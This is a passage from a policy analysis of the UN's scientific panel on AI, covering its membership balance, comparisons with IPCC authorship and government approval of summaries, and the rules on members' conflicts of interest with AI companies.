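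The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports how concentrated the technology is. The table compares its figures for 2025 with the panel's own membership.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |
| Panel members by nationality | 2 | 2 | 36 |
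| Panel members by workplace | 7 or 8 | 2 | 30 or 31 |

In the last row, members whose biographies give no clear location count under their nationality. The uncertain case is Maria Ressa, the co-chair from the Philippines, who is also a professor at Columbia University in New York.

Two countries have 90 per cent of the computing power but 10 per cent of the panel's seats. Expertise, however, is more widely spread than computing power. Even among the panel members who work in the United States, most are citizens of other countries.

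### What the balance may have cost

The shortage of frontier experience probably has little to do with balance. The selectors could have given both American seats to people who had trained leading models, but chose two university professors. They also appointed company researchers listed as French and German nationals. Either few people from the leading laboratories applied, or the selectors preferred others. The UN has not published the figures that would show which.

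According to the UN, the selectors assessed every candidate's expertise before they considered balance. If they set a high standard at that stage, the panel lost little expertise when they then chose for balance among the candidates who met it. With 65 applicants per seat, there were probably enough good machine learning specialists from many countries to fill the seats several times over.

The panel could lose more expertise in a narrow field. Suppose ten applicants had led the training of a frontier model and seven of them were American. Because the panel could accept only two Americans, it could take at most five of the ten, even if it needed more.

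It is also unclear how much company staff could add. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that 91 per cent of notable models in 2025 came from the private sector, and that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. A researcher from one of these companies would know things that outsiders do not, but would presumably need the employer's permission to reveal them. Such a member could still help colleagues judge the quality of a published test, but no rule for choosing members can give the panel access to the evidence that companies withhold.

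Only one of the preliminary report's seven areas is mainly about the science of AI. In the other six, someone who knows how a clinic or a labour market works may be more useful than another expert on training models. A panel with a different task might need more of those experts.

### What a narrower panel might miss

Evidence from the leading countries probably does not apply well elsewhere. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI compares two studies of employment. In the United States, workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI saw relative declines in employment of roughly 15 per cent. In Denmark, there was almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The studies did not cover identical groups, so part of the gap may come from their methods, but the panel takes the contrast as evidence that institutions influence AI's effects. If results differ this much between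 Denmark and the United States, findings from either country may not hold in Uganda.

Language is another example. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but the panel found that developers build and test AI models for only a small fraction of them. Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. Safeguards designed for American users may also not fit local habits. The panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages.

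These findings support the case for expertise on poorer countries, but a member's nationality is only a rough guide to who has it. The panel's reference list shows that its figures on language come from a paper co-written by Anna Korhonen, a Finnish member who works at Cambridge. Tuka Alhanai, from the United Arab Emirates, was the first author of another paper it cites, on improving AI in African languages. The selectors could have looked for this knowledge directly, without considering nationality.

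Members from more countries are still more likely to ask about neglected places, but they cannot cite studies that nobody has done. The panel admits that research on the effects of AI comes mainly from high-income, English-language settings, and that economic studies favour large firms and formal work.

The climate panel has the same difficulty after more than three decades. Eco-Business' *Climate science struggles with ‘blind spots’ in developing nations* reports that the IPCC found studies from developing countries were often not peer-reviewed or not available in English. Saleemul Huq, who headed a climate research centre in Bangladesh, said that even when rich governments paid for research in poorer countries, the lead investigators were often from the Global North.

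### Who writes the climate reports

The IPCC's record shows how far a panel can change its membership. Tandon (2023), in *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*, compiled about 4,000 author entries from all six sets of assessment reports and five special reports for the website Carbon Brief. She classed authors by the country where they worked, counting Europe, North America, Japan, Australia and New Zealand as the Global North and everywhere else as the Global South.

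In 1990, there were about 100 authors from around 20 countries, and 11 per cent of them worked in the Global South. By the end of the sixth assessment in 2023, that share had risen to 38 per cent, and authors came from 87 countries. Much of the change came from a fall in the United States' share, from almost 30 per cent to around 10. Over the whole period, the United States still had 699 entries, while South Africa, which had the most in Africa, had 60.

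Other counts of the sixth assessment differ. A study cited by the Gulf Times found that 35 per cent of authors came from developing countries, while the IPCC's own figure of 44 per cent included economies in transition. Such figures are hard to interpret unless they specify which countries are included.

*IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) classifies more than 660 authors by both citizenship and workplace. Half were citizens of Global South countries, but only 42 per cent worked there. Of the 59 authors at British institutions, 28 were citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. Scientists had told Carbon Brief that people from the Global South often find it easier to apply through a northern institution.

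The same definitions give a similar result for the UN Panel.

| | Citizens of the Global South | Working in the Global South |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC authors, seventh assessment | 50% | 42% |
| UN Panel members | 58% | 40–43% |

Global South nationals make up a larger share of the UN Panel than of the IPCC's authors, but the share of people who work in the Global South is about the same. Both rows overstate poorer countries' representation, because this definition puts Singapore, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Global South.

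*Who writes international climate change reports?* describes a study in which Corbera and his colleagues used CVs to map the training, institutions and joint publications of the people who wrote the fifth assessment's report on limiting climate change. More of them had trained in the United States and Britain than anywhere else, although the official list showed a wider range of countries.

The UN Panel may be similar, but only four of its members from the Global South have biographies that name the university where they studied. Three of them studied in Britain or the United States, and the fourth studied in China.

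A panel's methods and assumptions may be less varied than its members' nationalities if most members learned their subject in the same few places. Members who trained abroad can still understand their home countries.

The clearest figures on leading roles are for women. Tandon found that women's share of the IPCC's coordinating lead authors, who run the chapters, had risen over 15 years but in most reports was still lower than their share of ordinary lead authors. A panel can therefore improve the balance of its overall membership faster than that of its leadership. The UN Panel has one safeguard against this, a requirement that one co-chair come from a developing country.

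### Why a seat is not the same as influence

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* resolution (2025) required candidates for the UN Panel to promise to "participate substantially" in meetings, drafting and review. The work is unpaid. In the three months between its first meeting and its preliminary report, the panel met in person for three days and held more than 60 virtual meetings, about four or five a week. Presumably few members attended all of them.

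Suppose Inés Pereira, the invented statistician in Montevideo, had won a seat. She has a full teaching load and no research assistant. A colleague on the panel runs a large laboratory, where two postdoctoral researchers can search the literature before each meeting. The two members have an equal say in the discussion, but the colleague brings a draft for Pereira to comment on. Since most of a report's content comes from its drafts, the colleague will probably have more influence on the report, even if Pereira knows the subject better.

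Virtual meetings spare members the cost of travel, but some members have to join at inconvenient hours. In summer, a 10 a.m. call in New York starts at 10 p.m. in Manila.

The resolution does not guarantee money for travel to in-person meetings. It encourages governments, companies, foundations and others to help participants from developing countries through voluntary contributions, which must be public. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for their support, but does not say how much of that support paid for travel or who received it. The United Nations expected over 30 of the 40 members at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. It did not explain why the others would be absent, so it is unclear whether money was a reason.

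Three people from the United Nations University helped the panel with editing and drafting, and they answered to the panel on matters of content. This shared help is most valuable to members without their own staff, but three people cannot give each of the 40 members as much support as a good research group would.

Language adds to the inequality. Candidates had to apply in English, and people generally need more time to make the same point when they write in a second or third language. Readers are affected too. The UN published the executive summary of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* in its six official languages, but the report's page offers the full text only in English and French. An official who reads only Spanish therefore gets the conclusions without most of the evidence.

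Some IPCC authors have described such differences firsthand. Yamina Saheb, an energy economist with Algerian and French citizenship, told The Intercept (2022) that authors from sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia were treated as second-class participants. She cited technological disadvantages, expensive journal subscriptions and bureaucratic obstacles to getting research accepted. An IPCC co-chair told Tandon that "strong, dominant, often male voices tend to take over". These personal accounts are not evidence of how common the problem is. Measuring it would require tracing which members' proposals survived into the final text, but the UN Panel does not publish its drafts.

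### Representation abroad and capacity at home

A successful panel member may even make a country's position look better than it is. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion* draws this argument from its author's time at the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body. Senior officials there came from many developing countries, but some of those countries had few nuclear specialists and weak research institutions. Talented people had left to study in the Global North, and poor funding and career prospects made it hard for them to return. The author sees the same pattern in the UN Panel, where countries appear on the member list but few of their institutions do.

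Some of the article's figures are unreliable. It says the panel has 40 nationalities, but the correct number is 37. It also says that more than two thirds of the members come from the Global North or hold a second nationality there. The biographies cannot confirm this because each lists only one nationality. Under Tandon's definition, 17 members are citizens of Global North countries. But the article is right that most members, 23 or 24 of them, work in the Global North.

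Rita Orji, a Nigerian professor in Canada, may know both countries well, and her seat lets the panel draw on that knowledge. But it does not give Nigeria's government a laboratory that can test a model in Hausa or Yoruba. When the panel publishes a warning, a ministry still needs people in the country who can work out whether it applies to the systems the country's hospitals and banks have bought.

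The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Poorer countries start with less capacity, though, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

The argument is a good reason not to treat the list of members as proof that the gap between countries is closing. It is a weaker reason to object to the list itself, because Nigeria would have gained nothing if the selectors had rejected Orji and chosen another Canadian.

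### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Selection rules have the best record, at least for changing a panel's membership. The share of IPCC authors from the global South has almost quadrupled since 1990, under rules that now require each team to include authors from developing countries. Research in those countries also grew over the period, so the rules don't explain all of the increase. Nobody seems to have measured whether the change made the reports better or worse. But the IPCC kept its standing as its authorship changed, which is some evidence against the idea that broader membership ruins a scientific panel.

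The evidence for the other remedies is thin. Travel grants and paid assistants would remove obstacles participants have described, and would cost little compared with the value of the members' unpaid time. But none of the studies of IPCC authorship described here tested whether such support gives members more influence. The UN Panel could help to find out by publishing who received support and who drafted each chapter.

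More time might help members who have no staff, though it is harder to say how much. When governments argued in 2025 about the timetable for the next IPCC reports, some wanted them ready in time for a 2028 climate policy review, and others wanted more time to study the drafts. Both sides said their plan would be better for people from developing countries (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

Smaller roles can bring in people whom the selectors would otherwise overlook. Jose Antonio Marengo Orsini, who was born in Peru, took his doctorate in the United States and works in Brazil, began as a contributing author, writing a short piece on a particular topic. He told Tandon that he hadn't known what the IPCC was when he was invited. He has since worked on eight of its reports. This is only one person's career, but the UN Panel could easily try the same approach because it is allowed to consult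 outside experts informally. It could ask an engineer who has trained frontier models about one chapter and a nurse who uses AI in rural Uganda about another. That would supply both kinds of missing knowledge without changing the panel's 40 members, though an adviser who isn't a member would do less to persuade a government that it had been fairly represented.

None of this builds research capacity at home. Corbera thought the shortage of authors trained in the Global South might be a structural problem that the IPCC could not fix, and the UN Panel has even less power to fix its own shortage. It suggests joint doctorates, schemes to retain talent and national or regional AI safety institutes, but offers no evidence of how well such programmes have worked. Governments and donors would have to pay for them, and the results would probably come after the present members' term ends.

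## Whether government involvement weakens the findings

Governments can influence a scientific report by helping to choose its authors or by shaping its wording. The climate panel, the IPCC, gives them the most control over wording, since its member governments must agree on every line of the short summary that most officials and journalists read. Critics think this weakens the findings. Defenders reply that governments cannot easily reject a text they have agreed to, and that the authors can block changes the evidence does not support. The UN Panel gives governments no say over its text, and the IPCC's record helps show what the UN Panel gains and loses by this.

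### How governments approve a climate summary

A main IPCC report consists of long chapters and a Summary for Policymakers of roughly 30 pages. Governments "approve" the summary, which under the IPCC's procedures means that they have discussed it line by line. They "accept" the chapters as a whole, which means that they consider the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed them in that detail.

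The authors draft the summary, and governments send written comments before they meet. At the approval session, which lasts about a week, the co-chairs of the working group take delegates through the text sentence by sentence. Any member government can object to a sentence, suggest other wording or ask to cut it. If the full meeting can't agree, the co-chairs usually send the passage to a smaller group of delegates and authors to look for wording everyone can accept.

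The authors attend the session, and the approved summary has to be consistent with the chapters. If a delegate proposes a lower figure for sea-level rise than the chapter supports, the authors can refuse it. They have much less protection against cuts, because no summary can include everything in a report of more than a thousand pages, and deleting a true sentence usually doesn't make the summary inconsistent with the chapters.

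Under the IPCC's principles, governments must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, those who disagree can have their views recorded. Scientific differences go into the document where appropriate, and differences over policy or procedure go into the session report. No single country therefore has a formal veto. But recording a disagreement also takes negotiation, and late in a session it is often easier to drop the disputed passage.

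Strong findings can survive government approval. In August 2021, governments approved an IPCC summary that included the sentence "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land."

### The Berlin session of 2014

In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the third working group's summary on limiting climate change, part of the Fifth Assessment Report. The authors' draft included figures comparing emissions across the World Bank's four income groups. Emissions had grown fastest in the upper-middle-income group, which included China.

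The UN climate convention of 1992 divides countries differently. It lists the developed countries that are supposed to lead in cutting emissions, and the list has changed little since. Saudi Arabia is not on the list, although the World Bank counts it as a high-income country. Governments were also due to conclude a new climate agreement in Paris in 2015, and some developing countries feared that income groups in an IPCC summary would become a new way of dividing up obligations. Delegates could not agree, so they removed the figures and related text from the summary, though the material stayed in the full report.

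Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, had helped lead the IPCC chapter on international cooperation. In *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014), he reported that government delegates cut almost 75 per cent of the summary's section on that subject, including nearly all the explanations and examples under its headline statements. One or two countries could sometimes get a sentence removed. Stavins saw a conflict of interest, because governments were approving an account of negotiations in which they were trying to get their way. He did not accuse the delegates of bad faith.

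Other participants published competing accounts in the journal *Science* that July. Victor, Gerlagh and Baiocchi (2014), in *Getting serious about categorizing countries*, treated the cuts as a loss of information that policymakers needed. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), in *Political implications of data presentation*, thought that the way authors group countries has political implications, so it was too simple to say that politics had defeated science. A chart of emissions in 2010, for instance, draws attention to China, while a chart of all emissions since 1850 draws attention to Europe and the United States, though both can be accurate.

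Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, and his colleague Jan Minx defended cooperation between scientists and governments in *Mapmakers and navigators, facts and values* (2014). They compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators who choose the route. Scientists cannot completely separate facts from values, but they can show which value judgements each policy option depends on.

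The argument about presentation explains the dispute over income groups well. Printing several groupings side by side might have met the objection. The argument is a much weaker justification for the cuts that Stavins described, because removing an explanation of how climate agreements work does not make the remaining text fairer. The missing material was still in the full report, but few ministers are likely to have looked for it there.

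### Whether approval makes findings more cautious

Berlin may have been an unusually bad session. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts with approved texts across recent assessments and found that summaries generally grew by 17 to 53 per cent during government review and approval. Passages shrank only when they were politically sensitive and governments failed to agree on them.

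The paper's authors also followed one summary through every stage. Most changes came before the approval session, when the summary's authors responded to written comments, and mainly concerned clarity, rigour and explanation. Changes at the session itself focused more on policy relevance, a fuller range of examples and nuances of expert judgement. Some of the paper's authors had helped run an IPCC working group, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their method was more systematic than one participant's recollection.

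However, length is a poor measure of caution because delegates can lengthen a sentence by adding qualifications. A reader would need to know whether the approved findings claim less than the drafts did, and whether they later prove to have understated the problem.

Scientists can also be too cautious on their own. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists had tended to underestimate some changes. They suggested that scientific norms of restraint and scepticism lead researchers to avoid dramatic claims. If so, removing governments from the process would leave some of the caution in place.

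On this evidence, government approval probably weakens most findings very little and does the most damage to those that bear on what particular countries owe one another. Readers of the summary may not notice, because the approved text doesn't show where a figure was removed.

Governments can also reduce a report's influence by delaying it. The dispute over the timetable of the Seventh Assessment Report is about whether the main reports will be ready for the 2028 global stocktake, the next five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Governments failed to agree on the dates in Istanbul in January 2024, and again in Sofia, Hangzhou and Lima over the next 21 months.

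The European Union and many small island states wanted the reports in time for the review. Saudi Arabia and India were among the countries that objected to a compressed schedule, arguing that poorer countries need time to review drafts. That argument has some merit, since a ministry with two climate specialists cannot read three long reports at once. But a delay would also suit any government that wanted the review to happen without the new findings, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart.

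### A panel that writes its own rules

Governments could not delay the UN Panel's first report in this way, because it needed no approval from them. The UN says that it does not review the findings either, and that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Under the resolution, the co-chairs meet the General Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views". Governments can use these meetings to criticise the panel's work or ask it to cover a subject, but the resolution does not oblige the members to comply.

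The UN panel has no plenary, a meeting of all member governments, to set its rules. Oweke, the former negotiator for the developing countries, points out that the plenaries of the climate and biodiversity panels decide the rules on conflicts of interest, the preparation and approval of reports, and the role of experts, while their bureaus mainly apply those rules. The UN resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but it contains no rules for drafting, reviewing or approving reports and no procedure for adopting such rules. Oweke concludes that the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write the rules as well as administer them.

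In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres gave the task to the whole panel. He told its first meeting, in March 2026, that within a few months the members would establish their working methods, set priorities, form working groups and deliver an assessment. The members therefore had to agree on their methods while writing the report. Oweke considers this difficult for 40 people in different countries who meet mainly online and mostly have little experience of UN procedure.

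He also sees an advantage in letting the members decide how they work and how they deal with governments, because no state can then write a rule that protects its own interests. But the members can also change their rules during a dispute, and people outside the panel might not find out.

Publishing the rules would remove much of that disadvantage, and the United Kingdom asked for this on the day the members were appointed. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the British delegate said that governments would use the panel's reports widely only if they trusted its independence, rigour and ability to reflect different perspectives. He did not ask for governments to approve the rules, which the members would "agree between themselves".

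The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI appears not to have published such procedures by December 2026. The clearest public statement is a disclaimer at the front of the preliminary report. In it, the panel states that it had full discretion over the content, that the report represents "a broad consensus among its members", and that no member is expected to endorse every point. The members also declare "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

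The disclaimer does not specify how much agreement counts as a broad consensus. Suppose Inés Pereira, the invented statistician in Montevideo, sat on the panel and thought that a sentence about unsafe answers in Spanish went further than the studies did. She could argue against it in a meeting, but it is not publicly known whether she could demand a footnote, how many colleagues would have to agree with her, or whether the co-chairs could overrule her. The International AI Safety Report had rules on most of these points before its writers began. The UK government's rules of February 2024 required an open and publicly known process, subject to government confidentiality, and let an adviser who still disagreed have that view noted.

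A week after the preliminary report's release, Tech Policy Press published a critique by five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the critique did not come from opponents of the idea. The researchers noted that the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, and argued that the report had played down its disagreements. They wanted the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, its treatment of minority positions, summaries of its meetings and its responses to expert feedback.

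The criticism is fair, although the report does set conflicting evidence side by side in places, as with the American and Danish studies of employment. Readers can see from this where studies disagree, but not whether the 40 members drew different conclusions from the same studies.

The panel's calendar also gives governments some indirect influence. The UN had announced an "inaugural annual report" for the Global Dialogue of July 2026, but the panel had four months and produced a preliminary one. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, in May 2027. The members will therefore publish their first full report a few months before the UN General Assembly session that opens in September, when governments can decide whether to keep the panel. The members may well ignore the timing, but it gives them a reason to avoid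 offending a large bloc, and there will be no approval session where outsiders could see whether they did.

### Influence through the choice of members

Governments have more reason to care who writes a report when they cannot edit it. In September 2025, Rahimi-Midani reported that during the negotiations over the panel, Iran had declared that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States". He said that others, whom he did not name, quietly shared this view. He thought such positions undermined the independence the panel was supposed to protect.

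There is a reasonable argument for Iran's position. The Secretary-General chose the 40 names, and each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a candidate for Secretary-General, so a government without that power might prefer a method that gives every state an equal say. But Iran's demand, read literally, went further than the practice of the climate panel, where governments elect the bureau and the bureau picks the authors. The final UN rule gave states "due consideration" of their nominations and a vote on the whole list, which was much less than firm authority over selection.

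Ukraine was concerned that one of the experts was too close to a government. According to the United Nations, its delegate told the Assembly in February 2026 that he had "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia. He said that, based on the available information, this person had close links with various Russian institutions and a management role at a leading state-owned bank, which he called a potential conflict of interest. The panel's only Russian member is Andrei Neznamov, who works for Sberbank, in which the Russian state has a majority stake.

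Ukraine supported the panel's creation and joined the European Union's statement welcoming the appointments, but it is at war with Russia and would probably have distrusted any Russian nominee with an official post. The concern may still be valid, because a member who depends on a state-owned employer may be careful about what he signs. The same is true of members with public roles in other countries, such as Yutaka Matsuo of Japan. There is no public evidence that the Russian member or Matsuo has acted on a government's behalf on the panel.

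How much harm one such member could do depends on the panel's unpublished rules. If every member had to agree to every sentence, one member could hold up the text, much as a single government can hold up an IPCC summary. The disclaimer about broad consensus suggests that the panel does not require this. Under a majority or near-unanimity rule, one member out of 40 could argue and draft but not block the text. Publishing the rule would therefore answer part of Ukraine's objection without removing anyone from the panel.

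### A council of states with limited powers

Before governments settled on a panel without a plenary, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative proposed something between the UN and IPCC models in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. The General Assembly would elect an advisory council of 40 member states for three years. The council would approve the experts, comment on their annual report and vote on the final version.

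A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the report. It would exclude anyone who worked for a government or company or received substantial consulting fees from one, but would admit former employees. The UN's digital office would screen applications and propose a slate for the council's approval. Four working groups of outside specialists would give the committee material on capabilities and risks, impacts, access to AI, and development.

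Under this plan, a single dissatisfied state on the council could add a footnote stating its dissent but could not change the experts' text. Morse and colleagues compared the footnote to a treaty reservation, by which a country joins a treaty but records that it does not accept a particular paragraph. Each amendment to the text would need a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40 states.

The proposed panel's structure follows that of technical bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose 35-member board approves updates to nuclear safety standards. A two-thirds threshold seemed better than consensus because the panel would have to report every year on a wide range of subjects.

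A large bloc such as the Group of 77, which makes up more than two thirds of the UN's members, could reach that threshold. If its share of the council matched its share of the General Assembly, it would have about 28 seats, one more than needed to rewrite a passage. Its members seldom agree on everything, and the plan reserved some seats for each region and called for a norm of including the leading AI countries. Still, how well the plan protected the science could depend on who was elected to the council.

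Final approval would also need a two-thirds majority, so 14 states could block it. The proposal does not explain what would happen to the report if they did.

The working groups' own reports, a less conspicuous feature, might have limited the damage. The groups would publish them every six months, first as preliminary drafts and then, after consultation with the expert committee, in final form. The council would have no vote on these reports. If it removed a finding from the annual report, journalists and scientists could compare the approved version with what the specialists had already published. The experts would also follow a norm of including every credible position, so a dissenting scientist like Pereira could include her view.

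### What each arrangement buys and costs

| | Who settles the text | What one objecting government can do | What happens in a deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC summary | Governments, with the authors checking consistency | Hold up a sentence | Governments drop the passage or record their differences |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair | Comment through its adviser, who can record a dissent | The chair decides |
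| UN Panel | The members | Give its views to the co-chairs | No public rule |
| Oxford proposal | The experts, unless 27 states overrule them | Add a footnote if it sits on the council | 14 states can withhold approval, with no stated next step |

The summary of the UN Panel's preliminary report warns that concentrating AI capabilities in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". It also names the United States and China as the countries with most of the computing power. These statements resemble the material that governments removed in Berlin, because they sort countries in a way that some of them will dislike.

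In an IPCC session, a delegate would probably have asked to soften or remove the sentence. If it had stayed in, every government in the room would have accepted it, and a minister in Uruguay could have quoted it to any other minister without having to defend the people who wrote it. No other arrangement gives findings such wide acceptance. But some sentences are cut, and a report can take years to finish.

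In the Safety Report, Yoshua Bengio would have decided whether to keep the sentence, and any dissent would have been noted. That process is quick and makes clear who is responsible, but the governments have not agreed to anything. Under the Oxford plan, the sentence would probably have stayed, with a few footnotes showing which governments objected and to what. These footnotes would be more useful to readers than a deletion, which leaves no record of the objections.

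The UN Panel published the sentence because its members broadly agreed on it. Relying on its members' agreement protects uncomfortable findings better than the IPCC's procedure does, but it gives governments less reason to feel bound by them. It also means that no one outside the panel checks whether it keeps to its mandate. In its executive summary, the panel says that people can realise some of AI's benefits safely only with "dedicated investments and policies". That comes close to the policy advice the panel is not supposed to give, and an IPCC delegate would very likely have objected to it.

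Less government involvement may also make a panel's findings less relevant. United Nations University (2025) recommended that such bodies stay independent and avoid prescribing policy, but make their work directly applicable to the decisions governments face. IPCC governments agree on a report's outline in advance, so the report addresses questions they have asked. The UN Panel has to learn what governments want to know through its meetings with the Assembly and other consultations. Critics writing in Tech Policy Press could not tell how the Panel had ranked its topics.

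The UN Panel could get some of the benefits of government review without giving governments power over the text. The IPCC publishes the comments that governments and experts make on its draft chapters, together with the authors' replies. If the panel invited written comments on a draft and published them with its replies, a government could point out an error or a missing subject, and readers could see whether the members had a good reason for rejecting its advice. A government that disliked the result would also have less reason to claim it had been ignored. The process would take several weeks of each year's schedule and some staff time.

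## Independence from companies and donors

If the UN Panel invited comments on its drafts, some of the best-informed replies would come from AI companies. Their staff know how they trained a model, how it did in unpublished tests, and which safeguards users have bypassed. A panel without such staff has to judge the models largely from outside, but including them means asking readers to trust people whose salaries, and perhaps shares, depend on the products they are assessing.

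Governments on both sides of the 2025 negotiations wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies. However, the resolution bars UN employees but not company employees. A UNESCO official who works on AI ethics was ineligible, while a research director at Meta got a seat. United Nations University advised scientific panels to use private-sector knowledge while avoiding conflicts of interest, which is sensible but doesn't settle who should have a seat.

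The panel can have three kinds of ties to companies, which critics tend to treat as one. A member may work for a technology company, a member's research may depend on a company's money, or a donor to the panel may own shares in a company the panel writes about. A rule that addresses one of these ties often doesn't address the other two.

### What members have to disclose

The UN General Assembly made its rule on conflicts of interest stricter during the summer of 2025, between the draft of 4 June and the final text.

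| | Draft of 4 June 2025 | Resolution of 26 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by candidates | Encouraged | Required |
| Conflicts covered | "all actual, potential and perceived" | "all" |
| Timing | On nomination and throughout the term | On nomination and throughout the term |
| Members from one company | No limit | Two at most |
| Donations | Voluntary | Voluntary, and made public |

The change from "encourages" to "requires" matters most, because under the June wording a candidate could have declined to disclose anything. But the negotiators also dropped three useful adjectives, which distinguished actual, potential and perceived conflicts. If Inés Pereira, the invented statistician in Montevideo, sat on the panel and owned shares in a company whose model she was assessing, she would have an actual conflict. If she was discussing a job there, she would have a potential one. If her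 brother worked in the company's accounts department, she would have a perceived one, because an outsider could reasonably wonder whether it influenced her, even if she was certain it did not.

The final text covers interests that "may affect impartiality or independence", which include the shares and the job. But Pereira could honestly decide that her brother's post did not qualify.

The UN General Assembly's resolution also does not specify who reads the declarations. Candidates had to include them with their nominations, so the UN offices that screened the applicants presumably saw them. The resolution gives neither governments nor the public a right to see them. Members must keep their declarations up to date, but the resolution does not specify who receives the updates.

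The requirement for "full disclosure" also sets no threshold. A member whose pension fund holds a few hundred dollars' worth of Microsoft shares and a member with share options worth a million dollars both have a financial interest in an AI company, and both could have to declare it. In practice, a conscientious member who lists everything might look more compromised than a relaxed one who lists very little.

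The resolution also has no provision for recusal, in which a member with a conflict of interest steps aside from the work it affects, and no penalty for a member who hides such a conflict.

Other UN rules may cover part of this. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, its members have the status of UN "experts on mission", and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government "or other source". UN regulations on the conduct and accountability of such experts also apply, so a member who took orders from an employer could breach these rules as well as the resolution. The promise is less helpful with financial incentives, because an employee who owns shares in the company would have a reason to avoid findings that might lower their price, even without instructions.

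### How other bodies handle the same problem

The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures in 2010 and recommended a conflict-of-interest policy, which the IPCC then adopted. The Umeå researchers write in Tech Policy Press that, under this policy, individuals disclose their interests in confidence and a standing committee reviews them. The World Health Organization discloses its experts' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs made by private companies, goes furthest by putting each expert's disclosure form in a searchable public database.

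The climate panel is no more open than the UN Panel about publishing members' declarations, but it has a committee whose job is to read them. If nobody has a duty to examine a declaration, it may go unread for three years. Confidentiality may also make people franker about a spouse's job or a family investment, though it means outsiders have to trust the committee.

The two panels also differ in who writes the rules, because the UN Panel has no plenary to write them. If its co-chairs and vice-chairs do so, as Oweke expects, they will decide how to treat their own ties and those of the colleagues who elected them.

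The International AI Safety Report relies more on separating roles. Bengio largely kept companies out of the interim report. Company staff reviewed a draft of the 2026 edition and could point out mistakes, but the writers decided which comments to use. Readers don't know what the companies asked for, because the project doesn't have to publish reviewers' comments.

A member of the UN Panel who works for a company has the same standing as any other member. The resolution gives all 40 members a part in drafting and reviewing, and does not distinguish between them by employer.

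### Members who work for companies

By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. The UN's biographies suggest these jobs differ a good deal. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse's Microsoft laboratory in Kenya works with governments and non-profit organisations. Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce, which sells business software, and also a professor at Stanford. Joëlle Barral and Maximilian Nickel lead research at Google DeepMind and Meta respectively.

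Apart from Maria Ressa and her news site, seven members have biographies that name a firm they work for, run or helped to found. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank. Román Orús is a co-founder and the chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing, and Awa Bousso Dramé is chief executive of CoastGIS. Tuka Alhanai is a founding partner of Ghamut, an AI services firm. Vukosi Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI, Piotr Sankowski co-founded MIM Solutions, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, though he now directs a research laboratory.

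So 11 members, more than a quarter, have a visible tie to a company of this kind. The smaller firms attract less attention, but their founders can have more at stake in a single finding than a salaried researcher at Meta. A panel report that AI products for some market rarely worked would barely affect a large company, but a start-up that sold only those products might lose its investors.

Before the Assembly voted, Guterres told reporters that all members would be "independent of any government, company, or institution" (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). A member employed by a company can be independent only in a limited sense, speaking in a personal capacity and taking no instructions while still drawing a salary. Oweke doubts that governments can shield the panel from the industry's influence, and adds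 that some of the four firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees.

Such influence is hard to detect from what a member says. On 21 September 2026 a reporter asked several members about former AI company employees who had warned that the technology could kill everyone. Barral replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Her employer would like people to be less afraid of its products, but Ressa and Bengio, who do not work for AI companies, made similar points at the same event. Bengio wanted a "global rational discussion", including about how severe the risks are. The audience knew where Barral worked, but her remark could have come from either a careful scientist or a careful executive.

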